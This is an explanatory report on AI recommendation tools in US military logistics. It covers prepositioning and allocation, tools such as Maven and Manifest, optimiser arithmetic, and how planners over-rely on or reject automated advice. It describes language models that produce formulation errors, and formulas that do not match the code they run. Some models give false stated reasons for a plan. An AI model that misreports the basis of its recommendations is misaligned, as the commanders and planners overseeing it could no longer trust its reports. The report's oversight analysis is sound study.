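# AI recommendations in military logistics: when planners should trust, override or audit them

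## What logistics planners decide and what the software recommends

Military logistics is the work of supplying armed forces with fuel, ammunition, food, medicine and spare parts, and of moving the forces themselves. US Transportation Command (Transcom) handles the long-distance part, carrying troops and cargo worldwide for all the other commands and taking sick and injured troops to hospital. Planners there and in the individual services now have software that proposes plans. A recommendation is an allocation, position, route or schedule that software proposes and a person may accept, change or reject. A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision and leaves the authority with a person.

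### Three decisions

Planners decide where to keep stock long before a crisis. Placing supplies or equipment near a possible theatre of war, known as prepositioning, saves a long voyage later. But it ties up money and warehouse space, and a depot in the wrong country is little help. Maj. Gen. Gavin Gardner, whose 8th Theater Sustainment Command supplies the US Army in the Pacific, said in May 2026 that the aim was to stock forward "the right things versus stocking everything", which the army cannot afford. His command already uses AI to analyse demand for that purpose, according to Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026).

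US Army Pacific uses one supply chain to respond to natural disasters and prepare for war, so the same depots may have to serve both purposes. A good site for typhoon relief may be a poor one for a war. Fugate (2026), in *Project Spotlight*, describes a prototype from Rob Curry and Clay Woody at the University of Arkansas that identifies storage sites and routes that work in both kinds of scenario.

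Once a crisis starts, planners have to divide the available supplies and transport, and transport can be as scarce as goods. In late 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, began a prototype project to schedule and allocate transport flights so that fewer aircraft fly empty. Filling empty aircraft is relatively easy to agree on because hardly anyone loses by it. The decision is harder when two brigades want the same shells and one has to go short. Choosing between them requires a judgement about the battle, and a commander has to answer for that choice.

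Planners also have to reroute when a port or airfield closes, or when a host government withdraws permission to use its bases, ports or airspace. In April 2026, while Iran was holding up ships near the Strait of Hormuz, Transcom was sending aircraft through alternative airfields and storing its fuel at more sites, as DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reported. When a route changes, planners must revisit the other two decisions, because fuel must already be in place along the new route and an aircraft on a longer flight is unavailable for other jobs.

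Gen. Randall Reed, Transcom's commander, also wants routes that an enemy cannot guess. DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) reports that he wants to replace predictable routing with "randomized push logistics", in which supplies go forward without waiting for a request. This conflicts with efficiency, because a program that always returns the cheapest route will tend to return the same one.

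### From a request to a delivery

Suppose an artillery battalion is running low on shells. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) uses ammunition resupply as a case study because AI has made artillery targeting so much faster that the guns will run out of shells sooner unless resupply speeds up too. The tool it proposes does not exist yet, though parts may be in development. The quantities in the following example are invented.

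The battalion reports 900 shells and expects to fire 300 a day. Collecting such reports is hard. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the necessary data sits with individual units, in slides and home-made spreadsheets, and they rate access to it as a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) describes how a Marine planner must query several databases and cross-reference supply levels with maintenance records by hand to learn whether a deployed unit has what it needs. A person can first intervene at this stage, by correcting the count if, for example, 200 of the 900 shells are on a truck that broke down yesterday.

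Next, the software uses recent firing to forecast that the battalion will need 450 shells a day, so its supply will last two days rather than three. A planner who knows that the attack ends tomorrow can lower the forecast.

Two other battalions are also short of shells. The three need 2,400 in total, but the available trucks can carry only 1,500. The software proposes 700 for this battalion and splits the rest between the other two. The planner can change the priorities behind the split, add a limit (such as no convoys on the coast road) or rewrite the numbers. The logistics staff then review the plan, ideally with the operations staff, who know which battalion matters most on Thursday. The commander approves the plan, changes it or sends it back.

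Execution follows, and some of it may also run without a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's definition of an AI decision support system includes automating many of the steps that carry out a decision, such as writing and sending orders. A person can still stop the convoy, but doing so becomes more disruptive by the hour. A change takes only a phone call before loading but may mean losing a night's deliveries after departure.

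A count of overrides, which are people's decisions to change or reject a recommendation, will miss a good deal of what planners do. If the commander changes 700 to 900, a log can capture the override. If the planner instead lowers the forecast and runs the program again, and the commander signs the new plan, the log shows a recommendation that everyone accepted, although human judgement settled the outcome here too.

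Air Force developers have prototyped roughly this chain. At a hackathon, three teams worked on unit reporting, demand prediction and airlift routing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Forges Decision Advantage through Logistics C2 Hackathon*.

### Forecasting models, optimisers and language-model agents

One product may contain several kinds of program that fail in different ways, so it helps to know which one produced a given number.

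| Kind of software | Input | Output | In the artillery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model | Past and current records: rounds fired, fuel burned, parts replaced | An estimate of a future quantity | 450 shells a day |
| Optimiser | The forecast, stocks, vehicles, an objective and constraints | A plan | 700 shells for this battalion, on tonight's convoy |
| Language-model agent | Written questions, messages and documents, with access to other programs | Text, or a command to another program | A paragraph comparing two convoy plans |

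An optimiser is a program that searches for the plan that minimises or maximises some quantity, called the objective, such as total delay. Every plan must stay within certain limits, called constraints, such as the number of trucks. The Arkansas prototype uses mixed-integer programming, a standard method for problems in which some of the choices are whole numbers or yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a depot.

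A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by querying a database or starting another program. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* credits two generative tools, Thunderforge and Stormbreaker, with simulating courses of action (candidate plans) and recommending "optimal logistics configurations". In optimisation, a plan is optimal if no other plan within the constraints scores better on the stated objective. A language model's recommendation isn't guaranteed to meet that standard unless the model passed the problem to an optimiser and reported the answer correctly. A planner may be unable to tell from the wording of the reply whether it did.

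### Who acts, and who checked

Armed forces can use any of this software with one of three levels of human control. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action, so a convoy doesn't move until the commander signs. In a looser one, a person supervises and can stop the software, so orders go out at six unless somebody objects. In the third, the software acts alone within limits; for example, it may reorder up to 100 shells without approval.

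The last arrangement already exists for small tasks. Air Mobility Command, which runs the US Air Force's transport and tanker aircraft, has an AI project called NITMRE that searches planning records and chat messages. When a crew list changes, the software automatically adds the new person to the crew's group chat. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) reported from a Pacific exercise that the software had also added a local command post to a C-130 transport crew's chat, and that the command post then mistakenly alerted the crew for a flight. Even an automated step that looks harmless, such as adding someone to a chat, can lead to a real error when people act on it.

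Vendors' descriptions often don't make clear which arrangement applies. Air (2026), a software company formerly called Govini, says that its platform predicts fuel and ammunition demand for the US Army's 4th Infantry Division and "automates resupplies". That phrase could describe any of the three arrangements, so a buyer has to ask who can stop a delivery, and until when.

Even where a person approves every plan, the approval is weak evidence that they trust the software or have checked its work. Trust is an attitude towards the software, while reliance is what the person does with its recommendation, and either can occur without the other. A planner with ten minutes left may follow a plan she doubts. Another may think highly of the software but override it because he has just heard that the bridge is down. An approval records reliance, in that someone with authority accepted the plan at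 14:05, but it doesn't record whether she reopened the stock figures or read only the top line.

The software's speed makes its recommendations harder to check. In Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026), Lt. Col. James Toomey, a logistics planner at US Northern Command, says a tool on trial there can assess a disruption and offer solutions "in a matter of seconds". He says a group working from a spreadsheet would need days or weeks to trace every effect. If he is right, nobody will repeat weeks of work to check the answer. With the slower method, the people who built the spreadsheet had at least worked with its numbers themselves.

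Toomey also argues that staff who have worked hard on a course of action want it to be chosen, and that the software weighs the pros and cons more objectively. His point about attachment is fair. He adds that the software can find deeper issues than a group without the necessary expertise, but such a group is also the least likely to notice when the software is wrong.

An audit is needed to find out whether anyone checked the software's recommendations. It is a planned review of recommendations, inputs, overrides and outcomes, before or after action, by someone other than the approver. For instance, an auditor could plant a wrong stock figure in an exercise and see whether the reviewers catch it.

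### What is in use and what is on trial in late 2026

Nearly all public information about the American tools comes from the officials who run them or the companies that sell them. The clearest case of a fielded system is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme founded in 2017. It combines many data feeds in one map-based display and is best known for speeding up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to a senior Pentagon official speaking at a conference in September 2026, the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 since January. That figure covers every use of the system, and most of those people presumably don't use it for logistics.

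Transcom had recently started using Maven when Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) appeared. Its analysis centre, which does the command's modelling, was the first part of Transcom to use the platform. Maven holds data there on aircraft movements and cargo flows, and staff build small applications on top. Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent (2026) in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that specialists built about 33 of these applications in the first two weeks of the 2026 Iran war. By his count, roughly half remain in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) repeats his count but notes that it found no independent confirmation of the total.

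A military can field an AI platform without using it to recommend logistics decisions. Most of the applications that Samuelson described summarise or forecast rather than recommend. The Air Force's account of its hackathon describes Maven recommending airlift routes and cargo priorities, but only as something such tools "can" do, and alongside prototypes built in a week. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, is less confident about supply than about targets. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reported that he had named logistics among Maven's additional uses, but at the conference Harper covered, he said the department was not good at integrating supply chains "all the way back to procurement".

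The language models inside Maven may also change. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered these functions, but that after a contract dispute in 2026 the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging the order in court. If another company's model replaces Claude, what planners have learned about Claude's mistakes may no longer apply.

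CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users but doesn't describe them using it for logistics. The other foreign systems that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, mostly support targeting. The evidence below on logistics software is therefore American.

The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is a prototype. The Defense Innovation Unit, two regional commands and the Defense Logistics Agency launched the programme in August 2025 to anticipate needs and manage distribution weeks in advance, according to Jamison (2026), in *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*. Air Space Intelligence (ASI) and Watchtower Labs are each building a version, but public accounts do not make clear whether the two versions are competing or complementary. The tool is meant to combine data from the services and from commands such as Transcom,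 flag places where several supply chains depend on the same point, and propose ways round a blocked road, railway or port. Toomey's office sends the developers comments almost daily, and the first contract period runs until at least March 2027. Comments from future users can help developers fix a confusing screen, but they do not show whether the recommended plans are better than the ones planners would have made. In *ASI Awarded Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) Prototype OTA* (2026), Air Space Intelligence promises courses of action that account for "disruption, attrition, and constrained resources", but a contract announcement cannot show that the tool will produce them.

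The Marine Corps "logistics decision engine" sits on both sides of the line. It is a platform called Manifest, from the company Tagup, and a handful of Marine units already use it at lower levels. A change to Tagup's $2.1 million contract now extends it to some supply problems of Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, which is testing whether the software can replace several days of data gathering and compare courses of action by readiness, cost and risk within hours. On the supply side Manifest holds more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts, with lead times and locations. On the demand side it uses individual maintenance and service records, which headquarters have generally left out of plans for a whole theatre. Planners can put questions to it in plain language through a chat interface called Argus. (A separate and larger Marine Corps agreement, worth up to $115 million over five years,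 went to DEFCON AI for logistics command-and-control software; its first year covers mostly the technical groundwork.)

The only performance figures for the engine come from Tagup, which told Defense One that Manifest cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25 percent and the amount of materiel handled by 30 percent, "with no compromise to readiness". The article reports no baseline, no comparison unit and no outside evaluation. A unit will buy less if it plans better, but also if it lets its stocks run lower, and the difference will not show in purchasing costs until casualties arrive.

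## How an allocation is calculated and how it can be wrong

Before software can compare plans by readiness, cost or risk, someone has to express each of these measures as a number. A prepositioning problem with three sites and invented figures can be solved by hand, and it shows most of the ways those numbers can be wrong.

### Three sites and 120 containers

Planners have to place 120 containers at sites A, B and C before they know where a war will break out. They estimate the chance of war at 0.6 in the north and 0.4 in the south.

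| Site | Capacity (containers) | Delivery days, war in north | Delivery days, war in south | Expected days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| C | 100 | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |

The expected time is an average weighted by the two chances, so for A it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 days. Write xᵢ for the stock at site i, cᵢ for its expected delivery time, uᵢ for its capacity and S for the total stock. The optimiser then has to

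minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ = S and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ,

where Σ means adding up over all the sites. The first sum is the objective. Its unit is the container-day, so a container that takes four days to arrive counts as four.

A planner can solve this problem by hand by filling the site with the shortest expected time, then the next one. A takes 80 containers and B takes the other 40, which gives 80 × 4.4 + 40 × 5.0 = 552 container-days, or 4.6 days per container. Real plans need an optimiser because trucks, dates and kinds of cargo interact, and filling the best site first may use up a truck that another site needed more.

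An optimiser can also report a shadow price for each constraint, which is how much the best achievable score would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. One more slot at A would let a container move there from B, saving 0.6 container-days. One more slot at B would save nothing, because B already has 20 empty slots. A planner with money to enlarge one site should therefore look at A first. The shadow price at A stays at 0.6 for the next 40 slots. After that, no containers are left at B to move, so more slots at A would save nothing.

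The shadow price is also an average. An extra slot at A saves three days if the war comes in the north and adds three days if it comes in the south. The figure of 552 container-days is an average of the plan's totals in the two wars, which are 360 in the north (3 days per container) and 840 in the south (7 days per container).

Splitting the stock 60/60 between A and B takes 564 container-days, 2.2 percent more than the best plan. The difference is a tenth of a day per container, and few planners would claim to know their delivery times that precisely.

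### Where the errors come in

An optimiser can prove that no other plan scores better on the numbers it was given. The proof doesn't cover the numbers.

An allocation can be wrong because its data is out of date. Suppose 20 of A's 80 slots have filled up since the last stock report. The program still sends 80 containers to A, which has no room for the last 20. Had the planners known, they would have chosen the 60/60 split and lost only 12 container-days. The error is easy to correct in the plan but harder to correct once the containers are on the quay. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for all the US services, is still working on this problem. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the agency wants a single authoritative source of data because staff now have to consult several systems, and that inconsistent practices have made information hard to share. Its chief information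 officer, Adarryl Roberts, says some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver. Current records aren't enough to decide an order that far ahead, because the planner also has to guess what units will need years from now.

In the example, the planners forecast a 0.6 chance of a northern war. If that chance is p, A's expected time is 8 − 6p days and B's is always 5, so A loses its advantage over B when p falls below 0.5. The harm from a wrong forecast depends on how far the true chance is below that threshold. If the true chance is 0.45, the 80/40 plan takes 624 container-days against 618 for the best plan, or about 1 percent more. If it is 0.3, the plan takes 696 against 580, or 20 percent more. A southern war would not by itself show that the forecast was bad, since the planners gave it a 0.4 chance.

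An objective can also leave out something the commander values. The sum above gives a container of blood plasma the same weight as a container of tents, and it ignores how bad the worst case is. A commander who cares most about the worst case would prefer to put 30 containers at A, 60 at B and 30 at C, which takes 630 container-days whichever war comes. That is 14 percent more than the 552 that the plan with the lowest average takes on average, but far less than the 840 it takes if the war is in the south. Both calculations use the same facts about the sites, so better data would not have revealed the commander's preference.

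A missing constraint, by contrast, leads the program to propose a plan that units cannot carry out. Suppose the road out of A can carry only 50 containers in the first days of a war. With that limit in the model, the best plan is 50 at A, 60 at B and 10 at C, at 586 container-days. Without it, the program fills A and reports 552 container-days. Optimisers push plans up against the limits they are given, so a plan is likely to break an important limit that somebody forgot to enter. The same problem arises if the model assumes access that a host government refuses.

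The example has so far ignored that an enemy can work out which site is best and attack it. If A is destroyed, the 80/40 plan loses two thirds of the stock, while a plan with 40 containers at each site would lose one third whichever site the enemy chose. Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, simulated this problem with 20 military assets and five Indo-Pacific bases. Their baseline rule filled the most valuable base first, and its readiness score fell by 57.3 percent when the simulated enemy also preferred valuable bases. They then tried a program that proposes a placement, calculates how the enemy would shift its targeting in response, and repeats until the placement stops changing. It did up to 158 percent better than a program that ignored the enemy's reaction when the enemy had deceptive priorities, but made no difference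 against two other kinds of enemy.

These percentages are a poor guide to a real theatre, though the direction of the finding is more believable than its size. The paper's overall score multiplies readiness by geographic coverage, so a rule that ignores coverage was bound to score worse. The readiness result avoids that problem, but it still depends on how the paper has the enemy choose targets.

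An enemy may also manipulate the inputs instead of attacking the depots. In September 2026 Gen. Reed of Transcom warned that adversaries could use AI to manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", DefenseScoop reported. The article describes no case in which this has happened, but the example shows how it could. Suppose a sound reading of the intelligence would put the chance of a northern war at 0.3, but the enemy stages troop movements that raise the estimate to 0.6. The planners then fill A instead of C, and when the war comes in the south, their containers take 7 days on average rather than 3.3. The optimiser worked correctly and the enemy never touched the software, so an auditor has to check where the 0.6 came from as well as whether the program works.

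Reed also blamed supply systems designed for perfect knowledge and just-in-time delivery, and called them a "self-induced vulnerability". B's 20 empty slots look like waste in a model that counts only container-days, but they are the only reason the planners could absorb the loss of 20 slots at A with so few extra container-days.

### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours both options that really are better and options whose value happened to be overestimated.

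If three sites each need five days and planners estimate each time separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one day, the shortest of the three estimates will average about 4.15 days. A planner who picks the shortest estimate and promises it to the commander will therefore be late by about 0.85 days on average, even though none of the individual estimates was biased.

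The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original paper claimed. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that paper's figures after finding an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first published, and the planner picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.21 and the planner picks the best option 92 percent of the time. So the curse matters most when the options are close together and the estimates are rough, as is often the case when planners choose depots before a war.

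Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates before comparing them. The planner averages each estimate with a typical value for similar sites, giving less weight to estimates that are less reliable (statisticians call this a Bayesian adjustment). Suppose similar sites usually take 5.3 days. B has delivered for years, so its estimate of 5.0 gets a weight of 0.9 and barely changes. A opened last month, so its estimate of 4.4 gets a weight of only 0.25 and rises to about 5.1 days (0.25 × 4.4 + 0.75 × 5.3). B is now slightly ahead. If both estimates had been equally unreliable, the adjustment would have narrowed the gap without changing the order.

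The curse also affects how a buyer should read a vendor's forecasts. If a program picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost from a thousand candidates, the saving it reports is probably inflated because it is based on the winning estimate. The buyer has to calculate the real saving from actual deliveries.

### When a small change rewrites the plan

The best plan in the example changes in jumps as the forecast changes.

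| Chance of a northern war | At A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| About 0.417 to 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| About 0.333 to 0.417 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Below 0.333 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

If an analyst lowers the chance from 0.42 to 0.41, the best plan moves 60 containers, half the stock, from A to C. This saves 4.8 container-days out of about 630, less than 1 percent, and the model doesn't include the ships needed to move the containers.

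The US Coast Guard ran into this problem with a program that assigned 16 cutters (patrol ships) to weekly patrols, maintenance and training while minimizing total transit time. *Optimization and Persistence* (Brown, Dell and Wood, 1997) describes how, in the summer of 1994, a three-week period when the cutter *Sanibel* would be unavailable was delayed by three weeks after the schedule had gone out to the fleet. The program then made 52 major changes, each adding or removing a week's patrol, across 11 of the 16 cutters and 12 of the 13 weeks. The new schedule was mathematically optimal but useless to captains who had already planned around the old one.

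Brown and his co-authors then made the old objective a constraint, limiting the revised schedule to the original 570 transit hours, and gave the program a new objective of changing as little as possible. Swapping a patrol for something else added 10 penalty points, swapping maintenance for training added one, and changes to the *Sanibel* itself added none. The resulting schedule needed 11 major changes, five of them to the *Sanibel*, with no extra transit hours, and took about a third of the time to calculate. At least 41 of the original 52 changes had therefore been unnecessary for keeping transit time that low.

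They call this property persistence, and there are several ways to get it. Planners can fix a decision, as the US Army did when it rescheduled its base closures and some environmental studies could not wait. They can let a quantity move only within a range, as the same Army program did by keeping large construction budgets within 10 percent of the plan. For yes-or-no decisions, they can limit or penalise the number that differ between the old plan and the new one, which is called the Hamming distance. The Navy did this for submarines berthed at Point Loma, because moving a submarine between piers interrupts the services it came in for. Penalties also let a manager account for something the model leaves out, such as a storm next week. But some problems don't need a better model, and Brown and colleagues say that a phone call to relax a bottleneck always works better than a clever algorithm.

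The people who built the systems wrote these case studies, which naturally feature successes. Still, the *Sanibel* comparison is hard to dispute because both schedules came from the same data and neither used more transit time than the original.

In the three-site example, a persistence penalty of 0.5 container-days per container moved would keep the stock at A until the chance of a northern war fell below 0.375. That is sensible if the estimate fluctuates from week to week, but if it is falling steadily because the enemy is massing in the south, the penalty delays a move that the planners will have to make anyway and leaves them less time to make it. A stable plan also gives an enemy longer to learn it, which conflicts with Reed's wish for routes that nobody can predict. The size of the penalty is therefore a military judgement, and a commander should know that somebody has set one.

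### Different plans with nearly the same score

If several plans score almost equally well, planners can ask to see more than one of them. Listing the top three doesn't give them real alternatives. In the example, the second-best plan puts 79 containers at A and 41 at B, and the third puts 78 at A and 42 at B, so both are nearly identical to the best plan.

Researchers in public planning dealt with this more than 40 years ago. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) points out that some important issues never get into a model, because they are qualitative or unknown, or because the decision-makers haven't revealed them. Plans with nearly equal scores may differ a great deal on those issues. The paper therefore uses the program to find a few plans that score well and differ as much as possible in what they tell people to do. An earlier report on planning wastewater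 systems, *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981), let the cost rise 5 or 10 percent above the best plan's cost and searched for different layouts within that limit.

For the containers, a planner could use the method to find the plan that keeps the least stock at A without exceeding 552 container-days by more than 10 percent. That plan puts 41 containers at A, 60 at B and 19 at C, and takes about 606 container-days. In a southern war it takes 685 container-days instead of 840, and if the enemy destroys A, 79 containers remain instead of 40. The model doesn't account for an attack on A, but a planner who does can see that protecting against one would add about half a day per container.

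*MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) reports some experimental evidence that people decide better when given a few different alternatives instead of a set of similar ones. Energy planners use this approach today. *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models* (van de Laar, 2025) argues that a single optimum can mislead when the model is uncertain and the people affected want different things. For military placement, Norris and colleagues propose showing a planner three options with a sentence on the weakness of each. Their experiments are all simulations, so they don't show whether planners would choose better with the three options.

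Near-optimal alternatives use the same inputs as the optimal plan, so if the delivery times are wrong, for example, all the alternatives are wrong too. Someone also has to choose how far from optimal an alternative can be, which here is 10 percent. A limit that is too small hides real choices from the planner, and one that is too large lets in poor plans.

### What a language model adds

A language model can turn a planner's request into an objective and constraints, and can describe the answer in words, but an optimiser should do the calculation in between. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that language models used in military logistics would have to work with other tools, although this conclusion rests partly on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which are weak evidence.

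Suppose a planner types "keep at least 20 containers at C in case the war comes south". The language model should write x_C ≥ 20, and the best plan becomes 80 at A, 20 at B and 20 at C, with a score of 584 container-days. If it writes x_C ≤ 20 instead, the program runs without an error and returns the old plan at 552, which looks better than the correct one. Losing a constraint can never make the best achievable score worse, so a planner who compares two runs by their scores may pick the one that left out her instruction.

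Some mistakes don't change the answer at first. If the language model leaves out C's capacity of 100, today's plan is still correct because it sends nothing to C. But if the chance of a northern war later drops to 0.3, the same program sends all 120 containers to C, 20 more than it can hold.

Such mistakes are common. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), the most frequent are missing or incorrect constraints, especially those that rest on knowledge people in the field leave unstated. Wrong variable types, misread data and wrong objectives come next. *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process* (2026) adds invented variables and inverted objectives, where the program maximises what it should minimise. An inverted objective is easy to spot, because here it would put 100 containers at the slowest site. Unstated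 knowledge is the bigger worry for military use, because an ammunition officer wouldn't think to type that shells can't sit beside the fuel.

Published error rates vary widely, largely because the tests count different things. Whether code runs is a poor sign of whether the model is correct. The survey quotes figures from the evaluation of ReLoop, a method for checking and repairing such code. Code from DeepSeek-V3.2 ran 91.1 percent of the time but expressed the right problem only 0.5 percent of the time. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1 and 22.6 percent. These appear to be unusually hard cases, since *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) attributes a gap of that size to problems built from several interacting parts. It also cites a model that got about 85 percent of textbook problems right but 38 percent of industrial ones.

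The formulas that a language model displays may not match the code it runs, so a planner who reads the formulas has not checked the program that produced the plan. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, tested for such mismatches on 3,034 problems with language models of six sizes. Their program searches for a plan that either the formulas or the code allows and the other forbids, and for pairs of plans that the two would rank differently. If it proves that there are none, the formulas and code match. They matched in 43.2 percent of outputs, and only 25.2 percent of outputs both matched and gave the correct answer. Automatic repair raised those shares to 88.2 and 40.2 percent. Correctness improved much less than consistency, partly because the formulas and code can both leave out the same requirement, which comparing them would not reveal.

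Most tests also give the language model clean numbers, which logistics planners seldom have. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) put the numbers in separate tables, added columns of similar but irrelevant data, and made the model calculate some values itself. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.71 and 0.75 on three sets of problems when the text contained every number. When it had to derive values from tables with distracting columns, it scored 0.31, 0.38 and 0.52. Irrelevant data did little harm unless it resembled the relevant data. A depot table with separate columns for licensed capacity, planned capacity and free slots would pose the same problem.

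Liu and colleagues give partial credit when the final value is close to the true one, so their scores are not percentages of correct answers. The reversed constraint at C produced an answer of 552 instead of 584, which would still score about 0.95.

The answer keys are also unreliable, so some of the recorded failures may not be failures. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) had 11 experts check the test problems and found error rates above 15 percent in all but one of the collections. In IndustryOR, a set of industrial problems, the rate was 54 percent. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that its test sets contained missing data, ambiguous wording and wrong solutions, and that cleaning them took a month of expert review. Newer language models will probably also do better than those tested. Even so, the models' error rates are too high to ignore. None of the problems came from a military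 headquarters, so the error rate for real requests from logistics staff is unknown.

Planners can catch many of these faults without knowing the right answer. Li and Hai change one number at a time and check whether the result changes in a sensible direction. For example, more room at A must never make the plan worse, and the cost should be zero if nobody needs supplies. Their tests caught 56.1 percent of the main kinds of formulation error and raised no false alarms on correct models. An audit takes about 25 runs of the optimiser, each lasting milliseconds on their problems.

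That clean record depends on knowing what each number in the request stands for. When a language model had to work out those meanings too, only 23.2 percent of the flags on models that had produced the right value pointed to a real structural defect. A further check removed most of the false flags. The tests also miss any constraint that never affects the plan in the cases tried, so they could overlook C's missing capacity unless somebody tried a forecast that fills C.

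The description of the finished plan also needs checking. Some of the checks are mechanical. Zhang and colleagues test whether the reported plan obeys the constraints, whether its claimed score is correct, and whether any other plan scores better. The stated reasons for a plan are harder to verify. If the language model writes that A was chosen because it is secure, that is false even if A is secure, because the objective doesn't include security. A summary can also be accurate but misleading. "This plan minimises expected delivery time, at 4.6 days per container" is true of the 80/40 plan, but a commander who reads only that sentence won't learn that there is a 40% chance of waiting seven days.

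## Do military personnel follow AI advice too readily or too rarely?

Personnel can err by rejecting a sound recommendation or by following a faulty one, and both mistakes have cost lives. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its combat system had correctly identified as civilian. The crew rejected the system's output and relied on their own mistaken judgement, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to errors in automated identification and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

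The Patriot accidents are usually attributed to automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation, or missing a problem the system did not flag, despite evidence that the system is wrong. The *Vincennes* crew showed algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. An armed force has to watch for both, because telling staff to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

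### What an agreement rate hides

Suppose that software makes 200 recommendations and 180 of them are right. A planner called Adams follows 170 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other 18, correcting the 8 that were wrong but replacing the 10 that were right with something worse. She has accepted 60 percent of the software's errors, and her final decisions are right 89 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if she had followed every recommendation. Someone who saw only that she agreed with the software 91 percent of the time might mistake this for healthy trust with some scepticism.

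Two other invented planners, Baker and Cole, have the same agreement rate.

| Planner | Right recommendations followed (of 180) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 170 | 12 | 91% | 89% |
| Baker | 180 | 2 | 91% | 99% |
| Cole | 162 | 20 | 91% | 81% |

Baker is an excellent reviewer and Cole makes things much worse, but a log of approvals would show no difference between them. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the planner follows, which is 60 percent for Adams, 10 percent for Baker and 100 percent for Cole. The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the planner rejects, which is about 6 percent for Adams, zero for Baker and 10 percent for Cole.

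How much each rate matters depends on the software's accuracy. With 180 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, a planner improves on the software only if the share of errors she catches is more than nine times the share of right recommendations she overrides. Adams overrides 5.6 percent of the right ones, so she would have to catch more than half of the errors, but she catches 40 percent. If the software were right 99 percent of the time, the multiple would be 99. It is therefore hard to improve on accurate software by reviewing every recommendation, although the few errors that remain may be the ones that matter most.

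Calculating either rate requires knowing which recommendations were right. Even then, the rates don't show that the advice changed anything, since a planner who follows a recommendation might have chosen the same plan without it. Experimenters can deal with both problems by using questions with known answers and asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice.

### Friend or foe

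Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times with immediate feedback, then did ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

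In eight of the nine conditions, participants received advice after answering and could then keep or change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing and training, and they made the advice right or wrong at random. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

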